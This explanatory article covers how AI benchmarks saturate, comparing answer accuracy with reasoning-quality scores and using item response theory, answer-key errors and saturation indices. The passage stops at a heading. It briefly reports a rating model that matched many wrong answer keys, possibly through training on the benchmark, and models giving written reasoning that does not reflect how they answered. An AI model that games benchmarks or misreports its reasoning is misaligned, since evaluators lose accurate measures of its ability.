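# Benchmark saturation and the comparison of AI models: accuracy against reasoning-quality scores

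## What do accuracy and reasoning-quality scores measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Developers and outside researchers give the same set to several models and compare their scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

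Accuracy, the score most people quote, is the share of a benchmark's questions on which the model's final answer is correct. A model with 172 right answers out of 200 has an accuracy of 86%. Marking is simple when the answer is a letter from a list but harder when it is a sentence. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, five language models act as LLM judges. Each compares the response with a reference answer, and the response counts as correct if at least three of them vote that it is. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions that they represent. Evaluators compute benchmark accuracy, but they often want to know generalized accuracy.

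Accuracy cannot go above 100%, and a test can stop being informative some way before that. Suppose a teacher gives thirty pupils twenty times-table questions, and twenty-six of them score 19 or 20. Those twenty-six may include a child who learned her tables last week and another who can already do long division, and the marks do not separate them. This loss of measurable differences near the highest possible score is called a ceiling effect. The education researcher Coe (2025) describes it as scores bunching up at the top when they ought to spread out along the scale. The test can still show whether the class is ready to move on, but the teacher would need a different one to choose two pupils for a maths competition.

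A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than chance would produce. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense, and adds that saturation is not always a problem, because models may have solved the task if the benchmark was a valid test. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models tie well below the ceiling.

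Evaluators can also keep the same test and score the model's reasoning. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer (a chain of thought), and some zoom in on parts of an image as they go, so there is often reasoning to score. A reasoning-quality score is any score for the steps or evidence behind an answer, as opposed to the answer alone. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, argues that scoring only answers makes models look better at reasoning than they are, because it gives credit for correct answers reached through flawed logic or a lucky guess. If so, reasoning-quality scores might still distinguish two models after their accuracy scores no longer do.

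### One response, five scores

A bar chart shows a shop's bicycle sales over a year: 40 in spring, 70 in summer, 50 in autumn and 20 in winter. The question is how many more bicycles the shop sold in spring and summer than in autumn and winter. The answer is 110 − 70 = 40. The chart and the response below are invented, but the scoring rules come from published work.

| Step | What the model wrote | What the chart shows |
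|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spring: 50 | 40 |
| 2 | Summer: 60 | 70 |
| 3 | Spring and summer together: 110 | 110 |
| 4 | Autumn and winter together: 70 | 70 |
| 5 | Difference: 40 | 40 |

The model misread two bars, and the two errors cancelled.

The response gets full marks for its final answer. Chart benchmarks usually allow for imprecise reading. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) counts a number as correct if it lies within 5% of the reference, so any answer from 38 to 42 would pass. That margin would be far too wide for a year, since 5% of 2008 is about 100 years, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires years to match exactly.

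The next score is the share of steps that are correct, here three of five, or 60%. Jiang and colleagues call their version precision. They have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split a response into steps and judge each one that describes the image or draws an inference. Padding can raise this kind of score. If the model had correctly added that the chart has four bars and that summer's is the tallest, five of its seven steps would have been right, or 71%, with the misreadings still in place. Jiang and colleagues compute a separate relevance score, the share of steps that help to answer the question.

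Coverage instead starts from a list of the intermediate results that a good solution should reach, and measures how many of them the response contains. For the bicycle question, the list might have seven items: four bar heights, two sums and the difference. The response contains three of them, or 43%. It misses two because it misread the bars and two more because it never gives autumn and winter separately, though it may well have read both correctly. Padding doesn't affect this score, but brevity lowers it, and an unexpected method can too. For example, a solution could subtract winter from spring (20) and autumn from summer (20) and add the results. This is sound, but it never mentions 110 or 70, so it covers only five of the seven items. Jiang and colleagues address this problem by having annotators write down every method they can find and scoring each response against the one it matches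 best.

The fourth score, grounding, is a reasoning-quality score for whether an answer rests on the right part of the image, video or document. Suppose human annotators have drawn a box around all four bars, eight grid squares wide and five high, and the model has marked a four-by-four box inside it, around the spring and summer bars. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. This gives 16/40, or 0.40, so the model fails under a cut-off of 0.5. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the shared area by the area of each box in turn and keeps the larger result, so as to be fair to both tight and generous crops. The larger of 16/40 and 16/16 is 1, so the model passes. This rule is also lenient towards oversized boxes, since a box around the entire image covers the whole annotated region and also scores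 1.

Neither rule detects that the model looked at the spring and summer bars and misread both. Sinha and colleagues detect such misreadings by training models to write out the data table behind a chart and comparing it with the true table cell by cell, which reveals errors such as a 50 where the chart has 40.

The last score, consistency, needs a second question about the same chart. Here the question is how much autumn and winter sales would have to rise to match those of spring and summer. The answer is again 40. This time the model reads spring correctly, as 40, but misreads summer as 60 again and answers 30. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, build a benchmark from such pairs. In their example, a model answers that a batter has hit the ball and then that the ball is flying towards the batter.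 They give a pair a consistency mark of 1 if both answers are right or both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. A model that got everything wrong would have perfect consistency, so they add a stricter mark, robust accuracy, which a pair gets only if both answers are right. This is all-or-nothing scoring, in which one failure in a group loses the credit for the whole group. The bicycle model gets 0 on both marks because it answered only the first question correctly.

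So one response earns full marks for its answer, 60% for its steps, 43% for coverage, either 0.40 or 1 for grounding, and nothing for consistency. A second model might read all four bars correctly, add both pairs correctly, and then write 110 − 70 = 50. Its answer is wrong, but six of its seven steps are right and it covers six of the seven expected results. Accuracy therefore ranks the first model higher, while the step scores rank the second higher. The second model's error is common enough that *RefChartQA* (2025) gives it a separate heading among its worked cases, where a model finds the right parts of a chart but fails to combine them. On this question, the first model is more useful to a clerk who needs only the final figure, and the second to an analyst who plans to reuse the readings.

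Step correctness and coverage both score what a model wrote, which may have had little to do with how it got the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes valid written reasoning, whose steps are correct and fit together, from faithful written reasoning, which reflects the information the model relied on. It suggests testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes to match. If someone altered the spring figure in the first response from 50 to 80, the answer ought to move from 40 to 70. If it stayed at 40, the model probably didn't rely on the written steps.

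### Three meanings of "accuracy saturates first"

The claim that accuracy saturates first can mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the other two.

The first claim compares the accuracy of answers with the quality of the reasoning behind them on the same questions, as in the bicycle example. Li and colleagues build their benchmark around this comparison, sorting every response by whether the answer was right and whether the model looked in the right place. Of the four resulting groups, the interesting ones are right answers based on the wrong evidence and wrong answers based on the right evidence. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports answer accuracy alongside "rationale accuracy", which depends on whether a model zoomed in on the relevant region. To support the claim, a study has to give the same models the same questions,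 score each response both ways, and find that the models are nearly tied at high accuracy but differ widely in their reasoning scores. Reasoning scores that are merely lower than accuracy scores are not enough. If every model gets 60% for its steps, the step score leaves plenty of room for improvement but doesn't distinguish between the models.

The second claim is that models reach the ceiling on perception questions before they reach it on reasoning questions. A perception question is about what is in an image, video or sound and needs little inference or outside knowledge, such as how many bicycles the shop sold in summer. A reasoning question needs several inferences from what is given, such as the question about the two halves of the year. The evidence for the claim is accuracy on each kind of question, and both kinds are marked on the final answer alone. The vocabulary makes it easy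 to confuse this claim with the first one. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers routinely announce results on "reasoning" benchmarks that report only answer accuracy. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model answers reasoning questions correctly, but not how it does so.

The line between perception and reasoning questions is also partly a matter of choice. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020), a study of visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues count "What is next to the table?" as perception, but acknowledge that earlier researchers had counted such spatial questions as reasoning. Jiang and colleagues sorted their question categories partly by experiment. They ran two models with and without an instruction to work step by step, and provisionally classified a category as reasoning if the instruction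 helped. If it did not help, either the questions needed only perception or the models were too weak to benefit from working step by step, so human experts reviewed the questions individually to decide.

Selvaraju and colleagues also link each reasoning question to the perception questions it depends on. For example, a model may correctly answer that a banana is ripe enough to eat, but then answer "green" when asked its colour. Marking the answers separately gives two accuracies, which is the second comparison, while marking them as a pair gives a consistency score, which belongs with the first.

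The third claim is that models reach the ceiling on easy questions before hard ones, whatever the questions are about. This is true almost by definition, but difficulty gets mistaken for the type of question. Selvaraju and colleagues warn that reasoning questions are not inherently harder than perception questions. Counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square one in a picture takes only perception, yet it is arguably harder than deciding whether a banana is ripe. Shrinking the bars and removing the gridlines could make the bicycle chart much harder to read without requiring any extra inference. Adding inferences could also make the question harder, but *CURV* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a model writes from the depth of the question, meaning how many operations are nested inside one another. The bicycle question has additions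 nested inside a subtraction, whether a response takes five lines or fifteen.

To show that perception saturates before reasoning, a study would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, or at least show that difficulty does not explain the gap. This is hard because a question can be difficult in more than one way. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, which has 100 questions of each kind, the evidence fills on average 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions. The perception questions require seeing finer detail and the reasoning questions require more inference, so a plain comparison of the two accuracies mixes the two kinds of difficulty.

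## How does a score ceiling hide differences between models?

A question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Item response theory, a statistical method developed for school and aptitude tests, places test-takers and questions on one scale, so an evaluator can compare a model's ability with a question's difficulty. It accounts for the bunching of scores near the top of a test and lets an evaluator estimate how much information a comparison loses there.

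The method starts from a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. From the grid, the evaluator estimates an ability for every model (θ), and a difficulty (b) and a discrimination (a) for every question. The probability P that a model answers a question correctly is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model's chance of answering a question correctly rises with its ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. The chance is 50% when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, and the question's discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the discrimination is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The paper fits the curve to results from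 ProofGrid, its set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and repair logical proofs.

Ability is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 95% accuracy the odds are 19 to 1, or 2.94 logits. On a question with a discrimination of 1, each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whatever the model's starting ability.

### The same gap at different heights

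Suppose two models are one logit apart in ability, and an evaluator gives them easier and easier tests. Every question has a discrimination of 1, and all questions within a test are equally difficult.

| Weaker model's accuracy | Stronger model's accuracy | Gap in points | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 66 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 139 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 272 |
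| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 540 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 2,690 |

The difference in ability is identical in every row, but the visible gap shrinks from 23 points to about half a point.

The last column is the number of questions each model must answer if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test at the usual 5% significance level and a separate random set of questions for each model. To meet that standard, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies, the standard error is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n, and solving for n gives

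n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the 95% row this is 7.85 × 0.0661 / 0.0310², or 540.

Scores vary less by chance near the ceiling, but the gap between models shrinks faster than the chance variation does. Once the weaker model scores above about 90%, the number of questions needed, n, is close to 27 divided by its error rate, so if that error rate falls to a fifth, the test must be five times as long. The test needs enough questions for the weaker model to make about 27 mistakes and the stronger one about 10, so adding questions that both models get right doesn't help.

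Many benchmarks have far too few questions to reliably separate models near the ceiling. On a 200-question test, a model with 99% accuracy would make two mistakes on average, and the stronger model would make fewer than one. If their mistakes are independent, the weaker model ties or beats the stronger one about one time in three.

An evaluator with a fixed number of questions can run the formula in reverse to find the smallest difference the test could detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this before deciding whether the test is worth running. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing decisions in twelve languages, reports this figure for its own 322 questions. Even with a paired test, which compares two systems question by question and usually needs fewer questions, the smallest difference it could detect among the top five systems was 3.6 points at the stricter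 1% significance level. The largest gap among those systems was 2.8 points. With about 26 questions in each language, the benchmark does not rank systems within a language.

A perfect score is the extreme case. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered all 77 questions correctly on an official Law School Admission Test, and that DeepSeek-R1 did the same under different prompts. A model that would get 96% of such questions right in the long run still has about a 4% chance of answering all 77 correctly, so the two models could differ by several points in long-run accuracy. Item response theory cannot give a finite estimate of either model's ability from that test alone, because when a model makes no mistakes, a higher ability always fits its answers slightly better.

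### How much information one question carries

The same idea applies to single questions. A question helps to locate a model's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a right answer, and if that answer is not too much a matter of luck. The slope of the logistic curve measures the first of these and is aP(1 − P). The variance of a right-or-wrong answer measures the second and is P(1 − P). Item information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

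I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information about a model that has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. This falls to 0.0475 units when the chance is 95% and 0.0099 when it is 99%, so an evaluator needs about 25 questions at 99% to learn as much as from one at 50%. Information also grows with the square of discrimination, so questions with lower discrimination provide even less.

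The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. With two hundred questions that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is about 0.14 logits. It rises to about 0.7 logits if the model has a 99% chance on each question. For the rival one logit higher, the error on those easier questions is nearly 1.2 logits, which is larger than the one-logit gap the evaluator is trying to detect.

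Arkoudas and Batzoglou work through one question from a ProofGrid proof-writing task, with a difficulty of 1.19 and a discrimination of 1.53. A model of ability 1.2, about the level of Google's Gemini 3, has a 50.4% chance of success, and the question provides 0.58 units of information about it. For a model of ability −1.0, such as xAI's Grok-3, the chance is 3.4% and the information is 0.07 units, a fall they put at 88% (87% without rounding). This question is too hard to provide much information about weak models, which is the reverse of a ceiling effect. But the formula multiplies the chance of success by the chance of failure, so 3.4% and 96.6% give the same result. A model as far above the question's difficulty as Grok-3 is below it would get it right 96.6% of the time, and its answer would provide just as little information.

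For the same reason, whole tasks also measure some ranges of ability poorly. To quantify this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare the information a task provides over a range of abilities with the maximum it would provide if all its questions had difficulties at the middle of that range. One proof-checking task achieves 93% of that maximum for models between −0.7 and 0.7, but 21% for those between −1.9 and −0.6. It also has only a handful of questions above 1.2, so they warn that its ordering of the very strongest models is less stable. Another group of problems, built from logical formulas called Tseitin formulas, separates the top models well but hardly separates the rest, and 13 of the 24 models score together at the bottom of the scale.

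They conclude that a benchmark is not obsolete merely because its top two or three models score above 90%, since it may still separate the other models. That is fair for someone choosing among mid-range models, but the arithmetic above still applies in full to a choice between the top two.

A question that every model answers the same way carries no information about how the models rank. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed 1,685 such questions, 8% of their set, before fitting any curves. Every model had answered most of these correctly. Questions that models answer differently can also carry little information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that on three safety benchmarks, including SafetyBench, the vast majority of questions reveal little about a model of middling ability, while a few with high discrimination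 supply most of the information. On a fourth, SimpleSafety, the information is spread more evenly. A benchmark can therefore have fewer useful questions than its total suggests.

How severe the problem is for the strongest models depends on how far one trusts the estimates of question difficulty. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted curves to the answers of 12 models on 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. At the ability of the strongest model, 88.0% of the questions carried less than 0.0001 units of information. But that calculation treats each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and the difficulty of an easy question is hard to estimate, because a question that all 12 models answer correctly could be slightly or far below their ability level. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over that uncertainty, the share fell to 6.5%. The lower figure still leaves out questions that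 are nearly useless, because a question that a model gets right 99% of the time carries about a hundred times the threshold if its discrimination is 1.

The same analysis could confidently order only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. The uncertainty presumably comes mostly from the fitted abilities rather than from a shortage of questions, since random error in an accuracy score over that many questions is well under half a point. ProofGrid has a similar weakness, because it estimates two numbers for each question from only 24 models' answers.

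The curve also assumes that a single ability determines performance on every question, so that a stronger model is at least as likely as a weaker one to get each of them right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far real models can depart from this assumption. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a set of 5,761 reasoning questions, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order, and Smaug was better at a type of logical deduction. Averaging hid these differences in the overall score, and would have done so with or without a ceiling.

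A wide gap on a harder test does not prove that an easier test was hiding it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that on MATH 500, a set of maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%, but on one of their proof-writing tasks they score 35% and 94%. Converted to logits, the gap is about 0.4 on the maths problems and 3.4 on the proofs. If the maths test were an easier test of the same ability, with questions that discriminate equally well, the two gaps would be about the same. The proofs may call on a different ability, or something other than easy questions may be limiting the best maths scores.

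### When the real ceiling is below 100%

A faulty answer key holds down the best scores. If 4% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores about 96%. If neither of the pair of models at 95% and 98.1% ever matches a wrong key, their scores drop to 91.2% and 94.2%. The gap is nearly the same size, but the faulty questions add chance variation, so detecting the gap takes about 1,200 questions instead of 540. Comparing the models question by question would avoid much of this increase, because a faulty question that both models miss does not affect the difference between their scores.

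To allow for faulty keys, Land and Bikel use a version of the curve with two more numbers for each question:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The lower limit c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the upper limit d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. For a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, models become less likely to match it as they improve, because they find the true answer more often. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. A panel of strong models, whose verdicts GPT-5.4 combined, judged that 95% of the 200 questions with the clearest pattern had wrong keys. Faulty keys therefore lower the scores of strong models and sometimes raise those of weak ones.

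A model can even score higher than it would by answering every question correctly, if it reproduces the benchmark's errors. One model in the study, trained to rate other models' responses, matched 78% of the detected wrong keys, against 38% for comparable models. Land and Bikel think its training data may have included the benchmark, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. A model that always chose the right category would score about 89.5%, and one that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Successive generations of the LayoutLM family of models differ by between 0.19 and 0.82 points on this benchmark.

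Errors in a benchmark's answer key may not change the ranking of a wide field of models much, but they can matter a good deal more among the leaders. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because models fail on them. The best score among 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.90 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical), so about one pair of models in twenty changed places. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions in a test where a model picks the meaning of a word in context. The best models now score around 95%, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. Philippov and colleagues argue that when models are this close, a few annotation errors can decide the order.

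Better models cannot recover all of the missing marks. When three professional lexicographers independently labelled the hard items in that test, their agreement was only moderate (0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). WordNet, the dictionary behind the test, draws finer distinctions than experts can reliably reproduce. If a question has no settled answer, a better model can score higher on it only by luck.

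The largest corrections come from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers check six benchmarks for wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. The table gives the average accuracy over four attempts on three of these benchmarks, before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
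|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench, before | 39.5% | 26.5% | 46.5% |
| PHYBench, after | 87.6% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark, before | 53.5% | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark, after | 85.2% | 87.2% | 78.1% |
| HLE-Physics, before | 47.0% | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| HLE-Physics, after | 75.7% | 78.7% | 64.9% |

On PHYBench, the original grader created a difference between the models. It compares the form of two mathematical expressions, and in one case it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as the equivalent √6P/18. With corrected grading, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 20 points behind Gemini to level with it. On the other two benchmarks, the errors mostly made all three models look worse than they were, and their corrected scores were much closer to the maximum.

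CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, gives the cleanest comparison, because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the questions and used the same grader throughout. After the repair, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini shrank from 10.5 points to 9.2, but in logits it grew from about 0.4 to 0.65. Someone looking only at the points would conclude that the repair had brought the models closer together.

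The results on the other two benchmarks, PHYBench and HLE-Physics, call for more caution. The reviewers examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, then dropped the faulty ones. Removing those questions is more certain to raise GPT-5.6-Sol's score than its rivals' scores, so its lead over Gemini on HLE-Physics, which grew from 6 points to 14, may be partly due to this selection. The HLE-Physics set also shrank from 202 questions to 116.

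### Guessing raises the floor

Multiple-choice questions also compress the scale from the bottom. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%, which leaves 75 points to show differences in ability. Suppose each model guesses at random on the questions it cannot solve. The pair at 50% and 73.1% then scores 62.5% and 79.8%, and the gap narrows from 23 points to 17. Detecting that gap takes about 103 questions for each model instead of 66. For the pair at 95% and 98.1%, the number rises from 540 to about 730.

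Near the ceiling, guessing among four options makes the necessary test about a third longer, and guessing between two doubles its length. This is because the comparison there depends on mistakes, and a lucky guess turns a mistake into a correct answer. Guessing also reduces the information in each question. A question whose difficulty matches the model's ability carries 0.15 units of information with four options, compared with 0.25 without guessing.

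In practice, correcting for guessing may matter less than this suggests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted curves with and without a lower limit to models' results on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. Adding the limit slightly reduced misfit on the English science and engineering questions, from 0.125 to 0.122, and slightly increased it on the English medical questions, from 0.092 to 0.095. Letting questions differ in discrimination had made a much larger improvement, from 0.178 to 0.125 in science and engineering. One possible reason is that strong models seldom have to guess blindly, so a guessing floor has little effect on their results.

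### Effects that a ceiling creates

A score ceiling can also create a pattern where none exists, most likely when a study asks whether one gap is smaller than another. In the first table, the same one-logit gap appears as 23 points between weak models and 3 points between strong ones. If those rows compared two languages instead of two models, a small model would score 50% in Marathi and 73% in English, and a large one would score 95% and 98%. The larger model would seem to have almost closed the gap between the languages in accuracy, but the gap in logits would be unchanged.

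Working in logits removes this illusion only if the ceiling is at 100%. Suppose that unclear questions and badly formatted answers make every model lose 3% of its correct answers, so that the best possible score is 97%. The small model now gets 48.5% and 70.9%, and the large one 92.2% and 95.2%. In logits, the gap is 0.95 for the small model and 0.52 for the large one. The 97% limit alone makes the gap appear to shrink by nearly half.

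Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, checked their own results for this problem. They gave school-level maths word problems in 15 languages to 46 models, counting a model run with and without extended reasoning as two. They used logistic regression to estimate how accuracy depends on model size and on the amount of text available in each language, measured by pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For a model of average size, multiplying the pages by about seven raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.773. For a model 3.6 times larger, the gain was 0.265 smaller. This difference is an interaction, meaning that one effect changes with another, and it implies that larger models narrow the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Developers could act on this finding, so it matters whether the ceiling produced it.

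Because a quarter of the combinations of model and language scored above 90%, Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models closest to the ceiling. The interaction shrank from −0.265 to −0.205 with only the 29 models that scored below 95% in English, and to −0.188 with only the 20 that scored below 90% in English. This last group had no result above 90% in any language. They conclude that the ceiling accounts for between a quarter and a third of the original estimate and that the rest is real.

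They also tried the more obvious remedy of dropping every individual result above 90% while keeping each model's other results. This gave −0.245, but they do not rely on it, because removing observations according to their own outcome biases the estimate. Choosing models by their English scores is a milder form of selection, but the 20 models it leaves are the weaker ones, so some of the change may come from which models remain and not from the ceiling. Only 3 of the 20 ran both with and without extended reasoning, against 11 in the full set, so the check cannot show whether the ceiling also distorts the study's findings about reasoning.

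The same reanalysis shows that the ceiling also hid an effect. As the near-ceiling models were removed, the estimated advantage of a well-resourced language grew from 0.773 to 1.030. In the full data, that advantage appeared about a third smaller for a model 3.6 times larger; among the 20 models well below the ceiling, it was less than a fifth smaller.

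## How is saturation detected, and how common is it?

Researchers do not agree on how to decide when a benchmark is saturated. Some look for a score above a fixed mark, some compare models with people, and others check whether the scores still separate the best models. The same benchmark can therefore count as saturated under one rule and not under another.

### A fixed mark, a human baseline or a tie

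The easiest way to detect saturation is to set a score threshold. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any of those models reached 80%. This rule uses only the top score on each benchmark and ignores the other models. If the three best models score 82%, 90% and 97% on a thousand questions, the benchmark counts as saturated even though it still ranks them easily. A single threshold also ignores differences in the highest achievable score, which faulty grading can hold far below 100%, as it did on the physics benchmark PHYBench. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, conclude that a raw score threshold is not a universal criterion, because the leading models can bunch together below the maximum.

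Models are also commonly compared with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so that 105% means 5% better than people. Models have matched or passed people on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and have reached or come close to the human level on GPQA Diamond, which asks PhD-level science questions. This comparison is informative about progress, but a test can still separate models long after the best of them has passed people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, such as speeding up numerical programs, where a human solution provides a baseline but there is always room to improve. Human baselines are also often missing or inconsistently measured, which is why Akhtar and colleagues don't use them.

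Their definition instead requires the two conditions described earlier, a tie among the best models and a top score near the ceiling. A benchmark that meets only the first is stagnant. A benchmark's status therefore depends on which models exist, and it can change when a new model appears even though the questions stay the same.

The same idea works for single questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tries to forecast what new models can do from tests that older ones have mastered, counts a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answer it correctly. A benchmark can then be partly saturated, and its remaining questions can still measure ability. The label is noisy for borderline questions. If each of the three models has an 80% chance of getting a question right and tries it once, the question has about a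 51% chance of counting as saturated. Item response theory can serve the same purpose, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) used it to pick out datasets that separate the top models better.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first of their two conditions, the tie, into a number between 0 and 1. One of their examples is MATH 500, the set of maths problems from the previous section. The five best scores on their leaderboard were 99.2% (OpenAI's o3), 99.0% (xAI's Grok-4), 98.3% (DeepSeek R1) and 98.2% (both GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). The calculation uses only the highest score (s₁), the fifth-highest (s₅) and the number of questions (n).

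1. Take the gap between the two scores: 0.992 − 0.982 = 0.010.
2. Replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, n^0.5. Here that is √500, or about 22.4.
3. Find the standard error of the gap, √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5). Here that is √(0.0256 / 22.4), or 0.0338.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised range, R: 0.010 / 0.0338 = 0.296.
5. The index is exp(−R²), which is 0.92.

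Five identical scores give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low. MATH 500 therefore has very high saturation.

The second step, shrinking the sample size, has a large effect on the result. Akhtar and colleagues do this so that the index does not depend too heavily on the length of the test, but 500 questions then count as about 22. If all 500 count, the standard error falls to 0.0072, R rises to 1.40, and the index drops to 0.14, which moves MATH 500 from very high saturation to low with the same five scores.

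The other benchmarks they work through in detail also change. The last two columns of this table show the results of their calculation when every question is counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | R | Index | R, all questions | Index, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
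| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.01 |

All five move to a lower category. The exponent of 0.5 is a default, not estimated from data, so the number of benchmarks counted as highly saturated depends partly on a choice that could reasonably have been different.

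It is reasonable to shrink the sample somewhat, because the usual formula treats questions as independent and accounts only for the error that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the choice of prompt, leaked questions and small differences in procedure can shift scores by as much as the gaps in question. But the size of those effects varies from one benchmark to another, and an evaluator could measure some of them by running the test several times with different prompts. A fixed exponent instead shrinks the longest tests by the largest factor, dividing the 500 questions of MATH 500 by about 22 and the 2,500 of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, by 50.

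Counting every question does not give a reliable result either, because the categories don't suit that version of R. On MATH 500, the first-place model makes four mistakes and the fifth-place model makes nine. The resulting R of 1.40 is below the 1.96 needed for a significant difference at the 5% level, so the models are statistically tied, yet the index of 0.14 puts the benchmark in the "low" category. Five equally able models with independent errors would differ by about 1.6 standard errors from best to worst on average, which gives an index of about 0.07, so at the full sample size a perfect tie would usually be classified as low saturation.

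The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by how close their top scores are than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated. The conclusion that the top models are tied holds either way for MATH 500, but not for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. LiveCodeBench's index of 0.77 puts it among the highly saturated benchmarks, although its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart when all 1,000 questions are counted.

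### Ties below the ceiling

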